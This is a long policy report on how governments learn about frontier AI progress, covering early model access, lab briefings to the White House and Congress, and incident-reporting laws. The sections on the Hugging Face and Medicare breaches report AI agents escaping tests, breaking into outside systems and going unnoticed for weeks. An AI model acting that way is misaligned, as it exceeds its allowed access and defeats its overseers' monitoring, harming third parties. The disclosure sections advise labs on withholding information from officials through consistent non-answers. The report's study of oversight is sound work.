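OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case, although it came out before the framework existed. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially limit the model to organizations the government had vetted. In the same announcement, covered in Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of arrangement as a long-term default. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had worked with the government beforehand. Neither side seems to have disclosed when an agency first used the model.

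The invented example below fills in the missing steps. In it, the lab gives the government the full 30 days, and trusted partners then have the model for 13 days, the gap between the two GPT-5.6 dates.

| Day | What happens | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The main training run ends | The lab's staff |
| 1 to 59 | The lab refines the model, adds safeguards and runs its own tests | The lab's staff |
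| 45 | The lab asks whether the model is covered, and the NSA learns that it exists | The lab's staff |
| **60** | **Government access begins** | **An agency, for the first time** |
| 90 | Early release | Trusted partners |
| 103 | Public release | Everyone |

Officials here get the model 60 days after the lab does and 43 days before the public. The lab controls most of the 60-day delay because it picks the release date from which the 30 days are counted back. The lab could consult the NSA much sooner, since the order covers models "under development", and CAISI might get an earlier version under its own agreement.

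The administration seems content to see models late. At the August meetings, it encouraged companies to share them as close to public release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, because later training can change a model's abilities, but it also leaves less time to fix a problem.

### What officials learn from testing

Testing gives officials direct evidence of what a finished or nearly finished model can do. A success shows that the model has a capability, such as breaking into a well-defended practice network, but a failure is less informative. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

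Testers can easily miss models that a lab keeps for its own use. The order ties early access to a planned release, so a lab that never plans to release a model has no obvious reason to offer it. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but the public record doesn't show how many others the labs had at the time. Unreleased models can also cause trouble before anyone outside the lab tests them. According to Axios, an OpenAI agent's breach of the AI company Hugging Face drew attention to the framework's lack of a process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release.

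Training methods are even harder to see. Testers who use an interface get a model's answers, but can't see how it was trained. The weights wouldn't show which data the lab rejected or which experiments failed, either. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the scheme may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. A lab can decline to answer these questions, and should decide beforehand which ones it will answer.

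Officials also can't infer the speed of a lab's research from its models' test scores. Suppose they test two models six months apart, and the newer one solves twice as many hacking problems. The lab may have used far more computing power, found a better training method, or handed much of its research to AI. Each would imply something different about the next model, which may already be in training. Officials could learn a little more by asking when each model finished training, which would tell them how old it was when they first saw it.

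## Briefing the White House and Congress on capability progress

Officials can learn about an existing model from tests, but they mostly have to ask a lab's executives, in a capability briefing, what the lab expects to build next and how soon.

### How a briefing comes about

Either a lab or the government can request a briefing. A lab usually wants one when it is about to release a model or needs something from the government, and a committee wants one when a model is in the news. Chief executives tend to meet with cabinet secretaries and senators, while a lab's researchers and policy staff meet with committee aides. The aides may be the more useful audience, since they draft the bills and the questions for hearings.

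Most briefings are closed, which only means that the press and public can't attend. In a classified briefing, congressional aides and the lab's staff need clearances, while members of Congress have access because of their office. Nobody may repeat the classified parts. A lab's own test scores normally aren't classified, so a classified session is mainly useful for letting officials discuss foreign hackers or flaws that a model has found in government systems.

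The lab may give a live demonstration, present test scores or forecast what its next models will do. It may also estimate the share of its research that AI now leads, a figure some labs have begun to publish. A demonstration makes the strongest impression but measures very little, because the audience sees one run and doesn't know how many others failed.

Unlike a public hearing, which leaves a video and a transcript, a closed briefing may leave only slides and private notes. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress or the president's closest advisers. It covers agencies such as the Treasury, but a lab could argue that its slides are confidential business information. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from congressional aides and company spokespeople, who both want the meeting to sound worthwhile.

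### Previews and forums up to 2023

In 2021, well before ChatGPT made it famous, OpenAI sent its chief scientist to show lawmakers DALL-E, which makes images from text. In January 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, previewed GPT-4 at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress, according to the New York Times story *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*, as copied by News Sniffer. He said the model had better security features. OpenAI's own tests supported that claim when it released GPT-4 two months later, but users found ways around the safeguards within days.

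In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft at the White House. Two months later, seven companies made commitments to the White House that included testing models before release. That autumn Senator Chuck Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where executives, academics and critics talked to senators. His office published many of the participants' written statements, so the forums are better documented than most private meetings.

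Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought Altman's friendly reception at a 2023 hearing showed how well his private dinner with lawmakers had worked. She also objected that executives were encouraging the idea that AI is too hard for Congress to understand, which shifts accountability from elected officials to companies.

### OpenAI's briefing in January 2025

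Axios' *Coming soon* (2025) reported on January 19 that Altman would brief officials privately on January 30. It also reported that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would within weeks announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" able to do complex human tasks. It cited anonymous sources in government and at AI companies. Fortune (2025) called the story "rather breathless", and Altman told his followers on X to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

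Altman's audience included Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and Senator Mike Rounds, according to an Axios account relayed in The New American's *The AI Deep State*. OpenAI demonstrated an agent it planned to release by the end of March. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Urges US to Support AI Investment After DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Altman also argued for far more computing power and cited DeepSeek's new model as a reason to continue with Stargate, a $100 billion data-center venture. He had scheduled the briefing before DeepSeek released that model.

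Three days later OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the company's claim that its reports matched the work of a research analyst. Altman's short-term preview was therefore accurate. The anonymous sources were wrong about the timing. No agent released that winter could replace a Ph.D.-level worker on messy problems, although agents came much closer in 2026. Altman also predicted that agents would account for a single-digit percentage of economic value, but the reported version gives no date and doesn't make clear how that value would be measured, so nobody can check it.

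No public decision clearly resulted from the briefing. President Trump had announced Stargate the week before, and OpenAI had spent months pitching the Biden administration on a similar build-out.

### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations. Its announcement mentioned "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's hacking abilities, so some officials had heard about them before the public did. When The Verge asked for details, Anthropic's Dianne Penn confirmed that the company had briefed senior officials, but Anthropic wouldn't identify them. A co-founder also confirmed briefing the administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). The dates of the briefings and what Anthropic showed aren't public.

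The company said publicly that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in operating systems and web browsers, and could beat human experts at finding and exploiting them.

On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The meeting was meant partly to settle the company's fight with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Anthropic said the participants discussed cybersecurity, the AI race and safety, according to CP24 (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) quotes the White House calling the meeting "productive and constructive" and reports that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos. Neither side disclosed any test results or forecasts that Amodei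 presented, and the meeting may have been more of a negotiation than a briefing.

Mythos alarmed officials. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, describes days of urgent, round-the-clock calls. Bessent feared that AI-enabled attacks could destabilize banks, and the Federal Reserve held emergency discussions with bank chiefs that month. He and Wiles later pushed Trump to sign the June executive order on early access to models. Senior officials then met almost daily for months to discuss safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), which carried the same report. It is hard to tell how much of this the private briefings caused, because officials could also read Anthropic's published results and hear from companies using the model.

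Later evidence supported Anthropic's central claim. In June, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours during tests with intelligence agencies. The official added that this didn't mean the model could exploit those weaknesses in that time (Finley, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*, 2026).

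Senator Mark Warner had given a more alarming version at a hearing on June 11. He said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA. The Economist quoted Warner, and social media users turned the quote into a claim that an AI had hacked the NSA. The Economist's writer later said that the line shouldn't be taken literally and that he should have added caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI*. The NSA hasn't published its results, so outsiders can't tell whether Warner or the unnamed official was closer to the truth. The difference matters because a model that finds a flaw in a classified network may still be unable to get in.

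### Briefings to congressional committees in 2026

On April 23, OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The companies discussed their new models' hacking skills, the risk to critical infrastructure, and that day's White House memo on Chinese distillation. OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week. Little else about the content of the briefings is public.

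On May 13, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in a closed session. The chairman, Andrew Garbarino, described the demonstration in the committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). Anthropic told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, and it did. Mythos could also fix the weakness. The bank was presumably a mock-up. Garbarino didn't mention how well defended it was, how long the attack took or whether Anthropic had rehearsed it.

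He came away convinced that Congress must act soon. But he admitted, in remarks quoted in The News International's *It's scary* (2026), that he didn't know the answer and that "95% of my colleagues" don't understand what is going on in AI.

CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* found that several of the members who could have used the session most missed it, including the committee's top Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Those who came asked mainly about keeping the US lead in computing power and about which agencies were using Mythos. These were reasonable questions, but members wouldn't have learned from the answers what Anthropic was training next. Committee Democrats also asked for a classified briefing.

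In April, a counterterrorism research center had shown the same committee models with their safeguards removed. Representative August Pfluger called that demonstration "very scary" too. The center had no model of its own to promote, but it alarmed the members in much the same way. Their reaction to Mythos is therefore weak evidence of how much more dangerous Mythos was than earlier models.

The cybersecurity subcommittee followed up with a public hearing in June. A Google executive and the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified, but nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI did. As of early December, the witness list for another hearing, on December 10, included no frontier labs, though the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* says more testimony is to come.

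Altman returned to Washington in late July to talk about OpenAI's next family of models. His global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, promised "some really interesting capabilities", particularly for work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Semafor reported that Altman planned to see Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. At the time, officials were rushing to finish the early-access framework, and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Warner was also due to host Altman, but his spokesperson wouldn't disclose the agenda, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (2026).

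The models Lehane described were apparently the GPT-6 Astra family, which OpenAI launched on September 3. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking ability. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) noted that it was also much harder to monitor than earlier models. Lehane had talked mostly about work, but Altman may have been franker in private. The administration also reviewed Astra before its release, which gave officials a second chance to learn what it could do.

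OpenAI's failures came out separately. On July 21 it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which an agent had escaped a test. Irwin cites a Reuters report that other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Reuters published the report on September 4, so it isn't clear whether Altman knew about the hijacking before his July meetings. On September 29, Trump hosted lab chiefs at the White House, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

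Members of Congress eventually asked for explanations in writing. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked other companies (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026), and in December House Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). The letters suggest that private briefings hadn't answered the members' questions, though politicians write letters partly for publicity.

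### Reasons to exaggerate or play down

An impressive preview can help a lab win contracts, and news of it soon reaches investors. In 2025 OpenAI planned a Washington office that would double as a showroom, with early previews for some visitors. The company said "our technology is our best advocate" (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*).

Anthropic had a more pressing reason in April 2026, because the government was trying to blacklist it and would find that harder if officials thought they needed Mythos. In Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026), a source close to the talks called it "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without the model. Later tests mostly supported Anthropic's claims, so it may not have exaggerated at all. Officials should still notice when a technical claim also improves a company's bargaining position.

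Labs also want to look responsible. A company that warns about its own model seems candid and can hope to help write the rules. In *The Great A.I. PAC Crackup*, Krietzberg (2026) thought Altman's June meetings combined praise for the industry's safety policies with an unspoken plea against burdensome regulation.

Labs cite competition with China to support different policies. In May 2025, Altman told senators that badly designed rules could slow America down in the race (Goldman (2025)). Two months earlier, Anthropic's founders had planned to use their Washington meetings to press for stronger export controls (Axios (2025)). Both could be right about China, and an official can accept a lab's estimate of how close Chinese companies are without accepting the policy the lab recommends.

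A lab sometimes benefits from disclosing less. News of a failed training run could scare off investors, and an admission that agents escaped a test could prompt an investigation. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 also gave labs a reason to understate what a model can do. A lab might describe the same model as a breakthrough to an agency that could buy it and as a modest improvement to the NSA officials deciding whether it needs extra scrutiny. Lying to those agencies can be a crime, but a lab can mislead them using only true statements, so they should compare what it tells each of them.

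### The case for listening anyway

In early April, only Anthropic and its chosen partners could have known what Mythos was able to do. If the company had kept quiet until a government agency tested the model, banks and software companies would have had less time to prepare. Garbarino makes a similar argument about Congress, which he says usually reacts after the damage is done.

That is a good reason for officials to take these briefings, even from a company that stands to gain. Anthropic's warning became much more credible once intelligence agencies could run the model themselves. Officials can't check a forecast about a model still in training that way. They can rely only on the lab's word and the accuracy of its earlier forecasts, so someone should keep track of how those forecasts turn out.

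### What makes a briefing informative

Forecasts need dates, and they are better when they also name a test, a result and a probability. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg predicted that Meta and other companies would "probably" have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. He was right to give a year, but "mid-level engineer" is too vague to judge whether the prediction came true.

Officials should also get raw results, including failed attempts, and be told how many tries were allowed and who designed the test. Shortly before Altman's January 2025 briefing, it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, the set of hard math problems behind one of its most publicized scores. This doesn't mean the company cheated, but someone who saw only the score wouldn't have known to ask who funded the test.

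A briefing on next month's release can leave out the lab's most important model. Officials should also ask about the best model available to the lab's own staff and any model still in training, even if the results are rough. They should ask about failures too, such as escaped agents and missed targets. A lab that reports no failures in a year of briefings is probably leaving some out.

At least one person being briefed should know how to test a model. CAISI is the obvious place to find that person. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the center, now called CAISSI, were informally reporting to a White House office. This could put experts closer to the officials who meet lab chiefs, but it could also compromise their independence, since they may hesitate to contradict a claim that the White House likes.

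Suppose a lab briefs the Treasury secretary in January about an unreleased model called Heron. The table shows two versions of the briefing, and every statement in both is true.

| | Weak briefing | Strong briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | "Heron scores 80%. Our last model scored 20%." | Of 120 tasks, the last model solved 24 with one try each and 48 with ten. Heron solved 66 and 96. |
| Mock bank | One live break-in, which succeeds | Heron got in on 3 of 20 runs. The last model never did in 20. |
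| Next model | "Far more powerful systems are coming soon." | A half-trained successor solves 78 tasks with one try. Training ends in March. |
| Failures | None mentioned | Heron reached the open internet twice during tests. Staff took nine days to notice one case. |
| Forecast | "This will change everything." | A 70% chance that by June 30 the successor will break into the bank on at least 10 of 20 runs |
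| Audience | The secretary and a press aide | The secretary and a CAISI evaluator |
| Record | None | A dated four-page memo |

The weak briefing makes Heron look four times as good as its predecessor by comparing Heron's score with ten tries (80%) to its predecessor's score with one (20%). The gains are still large when both models get the same number of tries, from 20% to 55% with one try and from 40% to 80% with ten.

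Heron fails 17 times out of 20, although the live break-in gives the impression that it can rob a bank on demand. But if each run has an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who can make 20 attempts has about a 96% chance of getting in at least once. These figures give the secretary a reason, which the weak briefing did not, to advise banks to detect failed attempts and lock the attacker out early.

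The evaluator can check the lab's numbers by picking ten tasks at random and watching Heron try each one once. It should solve five or six. If it solves only one, the lab should explain the discrepancy.

The strong briefing is riskier for the lab because it reveals that training ends in March, which a foreign spy would like to know. The lab would therefore want very few people to see the memo. The Treasury should still keep a copy and review the forecast in July. One result won't prove much, but if the lab makes ten such forecasts at 70%, about seven should come true.

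## Deciding what to disclose and what the law lets a lab withhold

A lab can leave a lot out of a briefing, but it first needs to know which facts the law requires it to report, which ones officials could compel it to disclose, and which ones it may withhold. As of December 2026, the federal government has few standing rights to learn about a lab's progress, while California and the European Union have more.

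### What labs must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the law's main requirements: publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

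The risk assessments matter most for unreleased work. California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The office may therefore learn about a risky internal model that no federal agency knows about.

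According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, labs must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. A theft of weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The main case that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

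California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A month later, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act will cut the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. Each report will have to specify whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

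The European Union's AI Act requires more. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that plans to sell such a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, and it can learn this while the model is still in training. The company must also assess the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

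A voluntary code supplies the deadlines. Companies that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days. If thieves copied a signatory's best model and nobody got hurt, the company should notify regulators in Brussels within a week but might never file an incident report with California.

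Securities law works differently because its purpose is to inform investors. A listed US company must publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The US attorney general can approve a delay for national security or public safety. Companies request delays through the FBI, so a lab with an established contact there has an advantage in seeking one. A lab preparing to list its shares must describe its material risks in its registration documents. Even a private lab can commit fraud by misleading people who buy its shares.

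| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who gets the report | Deadline after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code | In force | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code |
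| US securities rules | In force for listed companies | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company finds the incident material |

Other duties depend on the lab's business. State laws require notice when hackers take certain personal data, and defense contractors generally have 72 hours to report a breach affecting sensitive Pentagon information. A 2022 federal law calls for critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but CISA has delayed the rules for doing so, so a lab should check whether they now apply to it.

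Congress could pre-empt state AI laws such as SB 53 but doesn't appear to have done so. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended them for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden them, and would have let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Until Congress or a court acts, labs have to comply with SB 53.

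California's law lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government and exempts those reports from public-records requests, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The permission to share doesn't expressly cover the summaries of internal risk.

### What officials can demand

When an official asks a lab for something, as the SI Force did in October when it asked for incident reports, the lab's lawyer should check whether a statute or contract term makes the request binding.

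A subpoena orders someone to produce documents or testify. Grand juries issue them in criminal investigations, and many agencies can issue their own. The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to answer written questions, even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power to ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet about their AI investments and partnerships. A lab can ask a court to narrow a subpoena or keep its answers confidential, but it usually can't refuse just because the documents contain trade secrets.

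A judge can issue a search warrant only after finding probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. The lab doesn't have to be the suspect, but the FBI couldn't get a warrant simply to find out how good a lab's next model is.

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval, but only for certain records, such as subscriber details held by communications companies and some financial and credit records. It can't use one to get a lab's weights, test results or research plans. A letter often comes with a gag order, so the lab's own liaison staff may not know the lab has received one.

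Congressional committees have much broader powers. A committee can subpoena documents on almost any subject Congress could legislate on, and it can publish what it receives. Trade secrecy isn't a reliable defense, so the lab's lawyers usually try to negotiate terms, such as letting aides read a document in a locked room. A letter from individual members, like the one 51 House Democrats sent in August, has no legal force, but ignoring it makes a subpoena more likely.

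The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry for national defense, contains the government power best suited to learning about AI progress. Section 705 allows the government to collect information from companies by survey, subpoena or inspection, and the Commerce Department uses it to study industries such as semiconductors. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods, so a lab that receives a survey should first check that section 705 is in force.

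### The 2023 reporting requirement

President Biden used the Defense Production Act to do what the voluntary channels still can't, which was to require advance notice of large training runs. His executive order of October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to disclose:

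- planned and current training, and how they protected it from hackers and spies
- who owned and held the weights, and how they secured them
- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things

The order also covered anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster.

The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had begun compelling these reports. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule under which companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. It knew of no more than 15 companies the rule would cover. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software companies in peacetime.

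Nobody tested that argument in court before the requirement ended. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and Commerce never finished the rule. It also hasn't published what the companies reported, so outsiders can't tell how much officials learned.

The threshold's main weakness was that it was based on computing power. A lab that found a much better training method, or handed more of its research over to AI, could make rapid progress without crossing it. Still, officials would have learned from a report filed six months ahead about training runs that they now hear about only if a lab chooses to mention them. A later president could try the same approach without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps section 705 in force.

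### Silence and false statements

Suppose a lab has a model stronger than the one it sells, and an NSA official asks its policy chief whether such a model exists. She can normally answer "Yes" or "We don't discuss unreleased models" without breaking the law. If she says "No" knowing it is false, she has probably committed a crime.

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a false statement to a federal agency about something that could influence its decisions. The speaker doesn't have to be under oath, the conversation doesn't have to be formal, and one word can be enough. False testimony under oath is perjury. The maximum sentence under section 1001 is normally five years. For Congress, the section covers committee investigations and reviews, so it may not cover an informal conversation with a senator.

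Section 1001 also forbids hiding an important fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court threw out a former official's concealment convictions because he had no such duty, even though he had volunteered other information on the subject. So answering one question doesn't automatically oblige a lab to answer others.

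The difficult cases are statements that are true but misleading. A lab's policy chief could tell an NSA official, "Our released model is the best one we offer," when the lab has a stronger model it hasn't released. Prosecutors would struggle to call that statement false, but if the official later learned about the stronger model, he would have good reason to distrust everything else the lab had told him. Investors have more protection here than the NSA does, because securities law treats half-truths as a form of fraud.

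A lab that wants to keep its unreleased models secret should give the same refusal every time officials ask about them. If it says "No comment" only when it has such a model, and "No" otherwise, officials will soon work out that "No comment" means yes.

Reassuring the public can also create liability that silence would have avoided. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, even though it had missed or ignored signs that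 agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The suit also suggests how much a determined investigator can learn. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. A federal official who attended only the company's briefings might not have known to ask for that number.

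### What a lab can still keep from Washington

No federal law requires a lab to tell an agency that an unreleased model exists, and the early-access scheme is voluntary. California's internal-risk summaries and the EU's notifications may reveal something about the model, but neither goes to the NSA or CAISI by default.

Training methods are the easiest to withhold. SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but the company must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. The EU can request technical documents about a model's design and training but must keep them confidential. In the United States, officials would probably need a subpoena or a Defense Production Act survey to obtain such documents, and a lab could contest how much detail either one required.

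**Internal use of AI in research.** A lab could hand half its research to AI agents without having to tell any US agency the proportion. This may be the most important gap in the law, since the figure would help officials judge how soon the next model might arrive. A lab that assesses whether its internal agents pose a catastrophic risk must send California a summary, but the summary needn't include how much faster research is going. A lab selling shares might have to disclose the figure if investors would consider it important.

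A private lab with no government contracts could lose the weights of its best model and have no federal duty to tell anyone, provided the thieves took no personal data. The EU code would require a signatory to report the theft to the EU, and a listed company would probably have to tell investors.

**Safety test results.** When a large developer releases a frontier model in California, it must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments but can usually withhold the raw results. The summary can therefore omit how many attempts a model had or which tests the lab dropped. A lab's own promises limit what it can withhold, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog, argues that OpenAI broke the law by not publishing assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI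 safety law with latest model releases*). A lab should therefore publish only commitments it has the time and staff to carry out.

### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI's handling of a break-in at an Australian government website shows why a lab shouldn't wait just because the law sets no deadline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave parliament.

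Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

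| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal |
| September 11 | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

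For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found the breach only when it reviewed old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. No reporting deadline would have fixed this monitoring failure, since deadlines usually start when a company discovers the problem.

OpenAI chose not to share its findings for the next 29 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports its explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account. The company later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The portal still had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a government server, and anyone else could have found it during those four weeks. Wanting a complete picture first is natural, particularly for lawyers, but Services Australia could have started fixing the flaw without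 knowing why the agent had acted as it did.

OpenAI also picked a poor channel, an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public that staff checked once a day. A message to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, would probably have reached senior officials much faster. Australian officials were slow too, and told the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Around the same time, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman. Marles said Altman didn't mention the breach, and it isn't clear whether Altman knew about it.

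No AI-specific law seems to have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on August 27, but it seems not to have applied because the breach injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

The delay still hurt OpenAI politically. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure took "way too long", even though he considered the breach's direct effects minor (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and a parliamentary inquiry questioned the company in October. In November the government announced plans for an AI regulator that could penalize companies for not reporting incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).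 Officials also recommended considering a new crime for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

A lab in this position should email a short first notice within a day or two of confirming the basic facts, and should phone as well. The notice can include the affected system, the date, the flaw and a person to call, and say that the investigation isn't finished. The lab can leave out the name of the model, what it was training for and how it performed on other tests, since the victim doesn't need any of that to fix the flaw.

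### Employees who disclose what their lab does not

Employees sometimes tell officials what a lab has withheld. SB 53 protects employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

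The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a lab can often withhold information from the federal government legally.

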